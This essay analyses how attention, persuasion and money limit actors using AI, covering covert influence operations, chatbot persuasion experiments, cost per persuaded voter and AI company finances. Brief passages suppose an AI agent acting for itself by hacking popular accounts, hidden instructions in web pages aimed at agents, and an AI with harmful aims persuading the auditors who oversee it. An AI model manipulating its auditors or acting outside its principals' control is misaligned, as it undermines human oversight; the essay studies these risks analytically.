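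These findings are compatible if most AI content gets almost no attention and a small share gets a great deal. If every post had one chance in 10,000 of going viral, someone who wrote ten posts would have a 0.1% chance of at least one success. Someone who used AI to write 10,000 posts would have a 63% chance. An actor that needed only one success could therefore gain a lot by posting more.

Real posts do not have equal chances of being seen, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on covert operations and scams, describes posts that operators generated in the same batch, some of which got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Even ten thousand posts will therefore reach few people if they all come from accounts that nobody follows.

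### Ranking systems as gatekeepers

A social media platform has far more posts than any user could look at. Suppose 2,000 new posts might interest a user today, and she will look at 100. The platform's ranking system estimates how likely she is to watch, share or reply to each post, sorts the posts by score and shows her the top 100. If AI doubles the number of posts to 4,000, she still sees 100, so a post has to outscore about twice as many others to be shown.

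The ranking system therefore controls access to an audience, and the platform can change its rules at any time. Deezer's exclusion of AI tracks is unusually strict. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which examines 27 social media platforms, finds that they most often apply their ordinary content rules to AI-generated posts or require labels. Platforms also define AI-generated content differently. TikTok's definition covers any image, video or audio generated or modified by machine learning, whereas other platforms use terms such as "deepfake" without defining them clearly.

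Results also differ between platforms. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports far less AI imagery in Instagram's search results than in TikTok's. The researchers suggest that TikTok may pay better for such content and that its short-video format may suit the material, though they think Instagram could catch up. An actor blocked on one platform can also move to another, so strict rules on one platform protect only that platform's users.

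Platforms have no general reason to keep AI content out. They make money when people stay, and a ranking system that rewards replies and shares will promote an AI-generated video that gets them. Platforms mostly hinder newcomers who have neither an audience nor the skill to provoke a reaction. An AI agent acting for itself would start in this position, with new accounts and no followers. It could buy advertisements if it had money, or take over popular accounts if it could hack them.

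### What covert operations have achieved

OpenAI regularly bans groups of accounts that use ChatGPT for covert influence operations, and publishes reports on them. It rates the operations' impact on the six-category Breakout Scale. In Category One, an operation stays on one platform and nothing suggests that it spread further. Higher categories require it to reach new platforms, established media or prominent people.

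For some time, influence operations that used AI had little effect. According to The Decoder, no operation in one early report got past Category Two. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes a group with apparent Chinese links that produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* calls the effect "basically nothing".

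In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described an operation that promoted a fake Israeli think tank, the International Burke Institute. The operators wrote their promotional posts with ChatGPT but copied most of the website's content. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled came from real academics. Individual posts got few views.

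Two more recent operations did much better. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian operation and an Iranian one, which OpenAI named Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, the Russian operators ran a fake research centre aimed at Latin America. They hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, to interview experts and write reports. Politicians in several countries made public comments that the operation had probably prompted. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to real outlets.

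| Operation | Category | Observed reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts about data centres | 1 | Almost none |
| Comments by Bogus Bylines | 2 | Little engagement |
| International Burke Institute | Low 3 | Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each |
| Articles by Bogus Bylines | 4 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Dark Clark | 5 | Public comments by politicians in several countries |

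Bogus Bylines is the most useful case because the same operators tried two methods. Few people responded to the political comments they produced in bulk, but persuading editors to print their articles gave them access to audiences that the outlets had spent years building. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reports OpenAI's view that, across the 30 influence operations it has studied since early 2024, those that got into traditional media usually reached more people.

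Using someone else's audience is thus the main way to overcome a shortage of attention. AI makes this easier because it helps non-native speakers write convincing pitches to American editors. But organisations also need work that AI did not do in these cases, such as recruiting local staff, and they rely on gatekeepers failing to check whether a journalist is real.

OpenAI's evidence is biased because it covers only operations that used OpenAI's models and that OpenAI caught. The most skilful operators may avoid its models or go undetected. The operators' own claims are worse evidence. People who sell influence to a government also need its attention, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. According to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, the operators' internal reports appeared to inflate their success with misleading calculations.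 The Russian operators also asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for.

### Officials' attention

The attention of officials is separate from the public's, and there is much less of it. A country may have millions of voters but only a few dozen officials who can decide whether a power station gets its permit. A small group that wants control of a state may care far more about those officials than about the public.

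Unlike social media users, officials also often have a duty to consider what people send them, and no ranking system discards most of the messages first. AI can write 1,000 objections in an afternoon, but if a planning officer needs ten minutes to read each one, reading them all takes her 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

Mass comments are older than modern AI. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had used simple software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of keeping the existing rules, which the commission repealed anyway. Officials can dismiss even millions of comments if they are obviously alike. AI makes it easy to vary the wording and argument of each comment, so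 officials cannot safely read one and skip the rest.

English councils are introducing AI to handle planning applications partly because residents send them AI-written objections, according to *The token race*, an Unpredictable Patterns newsletter essay that cites a *Financial Times* report of May 2026. The essay calls this a "weak signal" of an arms race in which citizens use AI to write to the state and the state uses AI to read what they send. It does not show that the objections have changed any decisions.

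A flood of comments may help an actor even if it persuades nobody. An actor that wants to stop a project may be content to delay it, and if officials spend four weeks reading objections, they don't approve anything during that time. The tactic doesn't help someone who wants a quick decision, or someone with one good argument, because officials may miss it among everybody else's comments.

If councils use AI to read objections, officials' time will limit the process less and the cost of computing power will matter more. A resident could then use a free chatbot to write objections that a council with a tight budget would have to pay to process. Officials would still make the decisions, but they would rely on a summary, so whoever designed the software would influence which objections they noticed. According to the *Financial Times* headline, the tool that English councils are to try comes from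 Google. A council could instead require people to object in person, which would keep out AI-written objections but favour residents who have time to attend.

### A company that already has the audience

Scarce attention limits a company much less if it already has an audience. OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each spent ten minutes a week with its chatbot, the total would be 200 million hours. At the illustrative price of $2.40 an hour, an outsider would have to pay $480 million a week for the same amount of time.

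Ten minutes is only 0.3% of the average person's weekly media time, so a television network may still take up far more of its viewers' time. But chatbot users have usually asked a question, so they are probably paying closer attention than somebody who has left the television on. Bestvater and colleagues report that 24% of American adults use chatbots daily. Even people who avoid chatbots meet AI answers in search results. According to Digital Applied's *Pew 2026* (2026), a summary of a survey of 5,119 American adults, 60% read AI-generated summaries there.

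The owner of a channel can also increase the time people spend on it. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports an experiment in which a news site added AI answers to its search pages for some readers. These readers spent 490 seconds on articles and search pages, compared with 409 for the others. About three-quarters of the extra time went to the search pages.

A chatbot company that wanted to use its audience could tilt its answers. The chatbot might recommend the company's own products, describe a proposed AI law mainly through its drawbacks, or leave out a candidate's best argument. The company would pay nothing extra to reach each user, and it could start at once. If only one user in a hundred asked a relevant question in a given week, the tilted answer would still reach 12 million people. (How far such answers change anyone's mind is a separate question.)

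A company that slanted its chatbot's answers would risk detection, and crude attempts are noticed quickly. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed the same day, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

Subtle bias is harder to prove. Suppose an unbiased chatbot would recommend each of two equally good products half the time, and a biased one recommends the company's favourite 55% of the time. An auditor could usually detect the difference by asking about 800 times, which is practical, but she would have to know that the unbiased figure is 50%. For most political questions, nobody can say what the unbiased answer is, and a company accused of bias can reply that its chatbot's answers reflect the evidence. The auditor could compare the answers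 with those of rival chatbots, or look for a sudden change that suited the company's interests.

Personalised answers make an auditor's work even harder, because each chatbot user's conversation is private, whereas all of a newspaper's readers see the same front page. If a company slanted its answers only for users who appeared to work in a legislature, an auditor with ordinary accounts would find nothing. Employees could still expose the slant, since somebody has to design it and others may come across it. A company can reduce the risk of exposure by sharing its plans with only a few loyal staff or by having AI do the work.

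Competition helps only if users learn of the bias and can easily leave. Switching to another chatbot takes a few minutes, but a user may lose a long history of conversations, and an employee may have to use whatever her firm has bought. Rivals have good reason to publicise a competitor's bias, but much less if they share it. For example, several AI companies might all prefer weak regulation, and a user who compared their chatbots would find that the chatbots agreed.

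The threat of losing users probably deters routine manipulation. A company that sees a 20% chance of exposure, and expects to lose a tenth of its users if exposed, stands to lose 2% of them on average. That is a large loss to risk for a few more subscriptions, but it may seem small if the company could gain a friendly government or defeat a law that threatens its whole business. The threat is weakest when a single decision, such as an election, is worth a great deal to the company and comes before anyone could uncover the manipulation.

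### When AI agents do the reading

AI can also save people attention, though Simon argued that an information system reduces the demand on an organisation's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. By this test, a chatbot that writes ten reports for a manager who wanted one does not save attention.

If people have AI agents read and choose for them, organisations will have to reach the agents as well. A shopper might compare five kettles before she loses patience, but her agent could compare 500. This would help a small seller with a good kettle and no advertising budget. It would also help an actor that can flood the web with text, because an agent can read pages that no person would open. Graphite found that AI had written 18% of the articles cited by the answer engines ChatGPT and Perplexity in 2025, slightly more than AI's share of the articles in Google's results.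 An actor may also try to manipulate the agent directly, for example by hiding instructions for it in a web page.

Human attention becomes scarce again when the agent reports back. The shopper will look at perhaps three of the 500 kettles, so sellers will compete for a place among those three. The agent's maker decides how it draws up the shortlist, and is therefore a gatekeeper much like the owner of a ranking system. The same company may also own the chatbot.

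Some people will let their AI agents make decisions without consulting them. An organisation could then win orders, subscriptions or even donations without any human attention, up to any spending limit the owner has set. Voters still have to cast their own ballots, though some may ask an AI agent whom to vote for.

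## Persuading people once they are listening

An organisation that has someone's attention may still fail to change their mind. Researchers measure success by the persuasion effect, the average change in opinion among people who receive a message, compared with a control group. For example, if 40% of a control group support a new tax and 45% of people who discussed it with a chatbot support it, the persuasion effect is 5 percentage points.

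AI models are now very persuasive in experiments, and in typed conversations they are more persuasive than even expert debaters. But the researchers pay people to take part, while a campaign has to find its own listeners. Finding them accounts for most of the cost.

### Receiving and accepting a message

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person first receives a message, meaning she notices it and takes it in, and then accepts or rejects it. If a campaign emails 100,000 people, 2% of them read the email and 5% of those readers change their minds, the campaign persuades 100 people. A more convincing email that won over 10% of readers would persuade 200, but so would the original email with a subject line that got twice as many people to read it.

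Laboratory studies measure only how well a message persuades people once they are listening, because the researchers provide the audience. They typically recruit people through a website that pays them to complete surveys, then show them the message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that almost all research on political persuasion by AI therefore overlooks the cost of getting voters to engage. The omission matters more for chatbots than for adverts, because a conversation stops if the person does not reply, whereas she can half-watch an advert while waiting for a video to start.

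### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

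| Human persuaders | Their persuasion effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers gave the 56 debaters a good chance of winning. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Yet no debater, and no other human persuader in the first two experiments, had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

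AI changes listeners' opinions more than human persuaders do in the same amount of time. A conversation with AI moved opinions by about 13 points, about 50% more than one with an elite debater and nearly twice as much as one with a canvasser.

In the fourth experiment, AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI model raised it by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of a pound is easy, so the result is weak evidence of how well AI would do if it asked for £500.

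### Why speed matters

Hackenburg and colleagues then brought back 43 of the debaters for about eight hours of coaching to help them catch up with the AI. The debaters practised against it and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The AI had led by 6.0 points in the original experiment with the debaters, and it still led by 4.1 after the coaching. (The 4.6 in the table compares the debaters with the AI's average across three experiments.)

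Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked better. Without limits, it wrote 294 words at a time and sent them almost instantly. When the researchers held it to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The most likely explanation is that a fast writer can make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

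Other evidence casts some doubt on whether facts are what persuade people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots told simply to persuade people with chatbots told to do so with information. On average, the instruction to use information made no difference. It seemed to help Claude models, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that relied more on sources and figures were no more persuasive than the rest, but opinions changed more in conversations that urged people to act, for example by signing a petition.

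The AI's method requires a patient audience. Six replies of 294 words total nearly 1,800 words and take more than seven minutes to read. A paid participant may read them all, but someone waiting for a bus can stop reading. AI could not deliver words nearly as fast in speech as in text, so its lead over people may be smaller on the telephone. These experiments did not test phone calls.

### How long the effect lasts

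Two large studies published in December 2025 also measured how much of the effect lasted. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points in conversation, compared with 6.1 points when participants only read a 200-word message it had written.

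Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked people about the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the US experiment, more than 2,000 participants talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Many of the other effects were larger, and opposition voters often moved by 10 points or more, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). Americans may have been harder to move because most already had firm views of both candidates.

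Lin and colleagues also found that factual claims predicted success better than most other tactics. But Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that some of these claims were false, and that chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those promoting left-leaning ones.

The studies largely agree about how fast the effect fades.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
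|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Five weeks | About 38% (5 of 13 points) |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Over a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Ten months (median) | 14% |

In Lin and colleagues' study and two others from 2025, between a third and two-fifths of the persuasive effect remained after about a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after ten months, by which time they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also did not detect an effect on new donations after four and a half months.

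A campaign that relies on such conversations should therefore hold them shortly before the vote, when rival campaigns are also buying advertising and prices tend to rise. It could instead talk to the same people several times, but this would take more of their time, and the studies do not show whether the effects would add up.

### What a persuaded voter costs

AI saves a campaign from employing canvassers to hold these conversations, but listeners still have to spend time on them. The median conversation in the 2026 policy experiments lasted 14 minutes, so ten million of that length would take about 2.3 million hours of listeners' time. A country of 100 million adults with as much leisure as Americans would have more than 200 times that many free hours in a single day. Paying listeners about £12 an hour, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, would cost a campaign about £28 million.

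Chen and colleagues went further in their 2025 study and tried to recruit listeners in the real world. They wanted to know the cost per persuaded voter:

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost of one exposure}}{\text{share of exposed people whose position changes}}$$

They first estimated the denominator of this fraction, in two experiments with 10,417 participants. In one, people either talked to a chatbot or watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that a state charges its own residents. Both methods raised support by about 13 points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The other experiment compared chatbots with real campaign adverts of 30–60 seconds on three issues, and again the chatbots were no more persuasive.

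To estimate the cost of a conversation, Chen and colleagues bought adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, at $3.63 each. The computing power to run the chatbot added about $0.05 per conversation, bringing the total to $3.68. Dividing this by the lasting effect of 5 points, or 0.05, gives $74 per persuaded voter. They also tried an advert that offered people $1 to talk, and recruitment through the survey website Prolific.

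| Method | Cost of one exposure | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video advert on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

According to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), the study's 2026 journal version gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75. Inference accounts for only $1 of the $74, so free computing would hardly change the result.

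A campaign would run short of willing listeners long before it ran short of computing power. Meta showed the advert that offered $1 to 8,253 people, and 73 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, said at least two things to the chatbot. If 130 million American adults saw the advert and responded at the same rate, Chen and colleagues estimate that it would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Inference for all those conversations would cost less than $60,000. (Whether 57,000 votes could decide an election depends on how close it is and where the voters live.)

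Even that may be too many, because the adverts came from a university, and people tend to respond better to universities than to other organisations. A campaign could show the advert again or offer more than $1, but each further vote would probably cost more, since the most willing people would already have replied. Prolific would run out much sooner, because it has around 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes.

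### Testing the estimate

Chatbots look cheaper than video adverts on these figures, but the comparison depends heavily on how much of an advert's laboratory effect survives when people are free to ignore it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this share, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, because field studies often find very small effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They also used the higher of two prices for adverts, which was the $50 per thousand views quoted by campaign professionals rather than Google's $2.70 to $8.10.

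| Share of the laboratory effect that adverts keep | Cost per persuaded voter at $50 per thousand views | At $8.10 per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $16 |
| 14% | $7 | $1.16 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $0.27 |

If adverts keep 14% of their laboratory effect, as the median expert estimates, they cost about $7 per persuaded voter, compared with $74 for a chatbot, so the ranking reverses and adverts become cheaper. They are also cheaper if they keep only 1% of the effect but are bought at the lower price that Google gives. At the higher price, they need to keep only about 2% to match even the cheapest chatbot figure.

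The assumed lasting effect of 5 points favours the adverts. It comes from the teacher's three-minute video, which Chen and colleagues chose because it had worked well in earlier research. Most campaign adverts are far shorter, and the second experiment did not measure how long their effect lasted. Even so, at 14%, the adverts' true lasting effect would have to be about a seventh of the assumed figure before the cheapest chatbot method matched them.

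The chatbot figures are not discounted for real-world conditions. They assume that someone who clicks on an advert responds as strongly as a paid participant, although paid participants seemed more willing to engage in the transcripts. If chatbots had half their laboratory effect in real conditions, the $74 figure would rise to $147, and if they had 14% of it, the figure would exceed $500. The right discount is probably smaller for chatbots than for adverts, because a person who types a reply has usually read something first. But Chen and colleagues counted every conversation with at least one message from the person, even if the person then left. Counting only people who wrote at least two messages raises the $53 figure to $73.

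The cost of persuading each voter also depends on when the vote takes place. It would be about $28 if people voted straight after the conversation, while the effect was still 13 points, and about $200 if they voted ten months later and only 14% of the effect remained. The second figure is only a rough guide because it combines two different studies.

Adverts are also easier to expand. A month of YouTube adverts would reach an estimated 42 million people. That would produce 21,000 votes if the adverts kept 1% of their laboratory effect, and about 290,000 if they kept 14%. On this evidence, a campaign that wants to persuade strangers would probably do better spending its money on ordinary adverts than on finding people to talk to a chatbot.

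### What newer models change

The chatbots in the 2025 cost study were older Claude models, which were about as persuasive as adverts. In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 participants and found that AI was more persuasive than adverts. On college fees for immigrants, AI raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, AI raised support by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advert. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advert blank, so the researchers had to adapt a result from their earlier study.

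A better model persuades a larger share of listeners. If the lasting effect grew as much as AI's advantage over the adverts, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3, the $74 would fall to between $32 and $49, still several times the $7 for adverts at the median expert's estimate. But the 2026 study measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so the lasting effect may not have grown, and the $74 may not fall at all.

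A newer model, even one that argues better, does not make people more willing to click on an advert or spend 14 minutes discussing politics. Yet a campaign would persuade more people by getting three in a hundred to talk to its chatbot instead of one than by doubling the effect of each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see digital content varies far more than its power to persuade each of them.

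Some ways of improving an AI make it only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power raises its persuasion effect by 1.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to each person added only about 0.4 points, so a campaign with detailed files on every voter would gain little by giving them to a chatbot. The final stages of training, which shape how a model responds, can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. The best combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, but about 30% of the chatbot's claims were inaccurate.

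AI could make the first step cheaper by starting the conversation itself. Political campaigns in the United States already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some campaigns and covert operations reportedly use AI to answer the replies. A campaign that has voters' phone numbers can reach them without an advert, and AI can answer a million people at once. The cost would then depend on how many people wrote back and kept talking, which the Meta test cannot show.

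AI developers could refuse to let their models do this work, but so far they seldom have. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot declined to persuade someone only once in thousands of conversations. Refusal would also do little to stop a skilled covert operation. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download, added a second model to pick its most persuasive replies, and found that the pair was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

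### Whether public disapproval limits AI persuasion

Many people dislike the idea of a campaign using AI to talk to them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described a hypothetical campaign to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. The campaign would contact them about an issue they considered important. Depending on the version, it aimed to inform or persuade them, using either a person or a chatbot.

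In both countries, people judged contact by AI less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and trusted the organisation behind it less. Openly trying to persuade people caused similar disapproval, even when a human did it. Using AI made a clear difference to five of the six outcomes, but not to people's stated willingness to take part.

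Disapproval of AI persuasion does not seem to make the arguments less convincing to people who hear them. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that said it was an AI changed participants' opinions as much as one that claimed to be human. Many participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues changed their views even though, according to a press release from Nature Asia, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. However, all these people had agreed to take part in a study. Those who most dislike AI persuasion may refuse to start a conversation, so experiments would not measure its effect on them.

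Disapproval could also lose a campaign votes among people who never talk to its chatbot. In the Meta test, the campaign would have persuaded about one voter for every 2,300 people who saw the advert. If the advert annoyed one other person in 2,300 enough to turn them against the campaign, the gain would disappear. Voters who find a chatbot irritating may still prefer the candidate who sent it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results cannot show whether disapproval would lose votes, because they asked about imagined contact and did not measure votes.

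An organisation can avoid much of the disapproval by hiding its use of AI. Hiding it is getting harder for lawful campaigns, because the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are moving towards requiring disclosure. A covert operation already lies about who it is and is unlikely to obey such rules, so disapproval restrains it only if someone exposes it.

### Persuaders who need few new listeners

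The cost of finding listeners mainly limits campaigns and covert operations that must persuade many strangers. An AI company does not need to pay for adverts to reach people who already consult its chatbot. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), 13% of eligible UK voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI company could favour one of two campaigns with equal access to its AI by choosing which positions its models will argue for.

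A small group that wants control of a state could spend fourteen minutes with each of 200 officials in 47 hours, if it could get the meetings. Officials may also be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments, who didn't know the persuaders and had little at stake. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, and officials probably know a lot about their own fields. They may also listen more to a colleague they have trusted for years than to a chatbot that makes 37 claims.

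AI agents acting for themselves may already have the attention of the people they most need to persuade, since users and supervisors read the agents' output as part of their work. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with harmful aims could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it. It would need no advertising budget, and persuading one auditor could be worth more to it than persuading thousands of voters. Auditors might protect themselves by limiting the system to short, slow messages, since those limits removed AI's lead over the coached debaters, but they would then learn less from the system about its work.

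## Money from customers, investors and AI agents' own earnings

Money buys advertisements, staff and computers, so an organisation with plenty of money can ease most other shortages. AI can lower an organisation's costs, but other people still have to choose to give it money. The largest AI companies have found many people willing to do so. AI agents have earned little in experiments so far, and an agent working for itself would also struggle to find a bank willing to deal with it.

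### Revenue, profit, cash and capital

Suppose a bakery sells $300,000 of bread in a year, which is its revenue, and spends $280,000 on flour, wages and rent. It also pays $30,000 for an oven that will last ten years. Accountants spread that cost over the ten years, so the oven takes $3,000 off this year's profit, leaving $17,000. The bakery's cash still falls by $10,000, because it paid for the whole oven this year. If the baker's cousin then puts in $50,000 for a share of the business, that money is invested capital, which adds to the bakery's cash but not to its revenue or profit.

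| Sum | What it measures | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales over a period | Customers |
| Profit | Revenue minus costs | Customers, and suppliers who raise their prices |
| Cash | Money the company can spend now | Creditors who demand payment, and the bank that holds it |
| Invested capital | Money from people who expect a return | Investors and lenders |

A company that makes a large loss is not always short of money, and it can survive years of losses if it has enough cash. A profitable company can still fail if its bills fall due before its customers pay.

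*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) describes the accounts Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2026 the company made a net loss of $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. But $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. Investors' enthusiasm raised Anthropic's value, and so the value of the shares it might owe, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The charge cost Anthropic no cash, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion.

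### What keeps customers and investors paying

Customers who pay monthly for an AI model will keep paying only if they find it worth the price. OpenAI's sales stalled in October and November 2026, largely because its new model, GPT-6.2, was poorly received, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Customers spent less than OpenAI had expected, without having to organise against it or object to its plans.

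Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract and could leave, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

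Investors pay for gains they expect later, so they can fund a company for years before its customers cover its costs. Once they have bought new shares, they cannot ask the company for their money back and can only sell the shares to somebody else. Their main power is to refuse the company more money, which matters little if the company does not need it.

Anthropic's founders have also limited investors' voting power. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the seven co-founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key matters. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that after the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The founders' majority makes that promise easier to keep, but it would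 also prevent investors from outvoting them on key matters if they wanted to break it.

A company has to please both customers and investors only if it is short of both revenue and capital. With enough capital, it can disappoint customers for a while, for instance by keeping its best model for its own use, and with enough revenue it can ignore investors.

Lobbying is cheap by these standards. Spending $100 million on lobbyists and political donations would take 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A shortage of money would limit its spending on data centres long before it limited its direct spending on influence.

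### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

AI companies often describe their size by a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A company that earned $4 billion in November has a run rate of $48 billion, even if it earned only $30 billion over the whole year. According to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), the recent period may be a quarter, a month or even a single day. To calculate its run rate, OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage.

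Such loose figures can mislead. In late September 2026, a *Scoop* article cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion (Mills, 2026). OpenAI's chief financial officer later said it was close to $50 billion at the end of that month. Leaked figures for the end of November were also about $50 billion, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast. The earlier sources were either wrong or using a different definition.

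Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because it has sold shares to the public. US rules require companies to have the annual accounts in a prospectus audited, but usually not part-year accounts. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion is therefore audited, but its 2026 figures are the company's own. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* gives its third-quarter revenue. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from leaks, including the quarterly revenue in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* and the losses in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

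| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion (leaked) | $17 billion (company-stated) |
| The same revenue scaled up to a year | $40 billion | $68 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion (leaked) | $0.6 billion (company-stated) |
| Cash and similar reserves | Over $130 billion in September (company-stated) | $132 billion in June (company-stated) |
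| Computing commitments | About $750 billion by 2030 (press report) | At least $266 billion by mid-2030 (company-stated) |

The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so the revenue gap between them is only approximate. OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns, and the difference between the two companies' losses is too large to be explained by how they count revenue.

According to a leaked figure reported by Forlini, OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned. At that rate, its reserves would last just under three years. But its computing commitments, at $750 billion, are much larger than those reserves. If they fall due from 2027 to 2030, OpenAI would need revenue of about $155 billion a year, three times its present run rate, to cover what its reserves cannot, before paying for staff or anything else.

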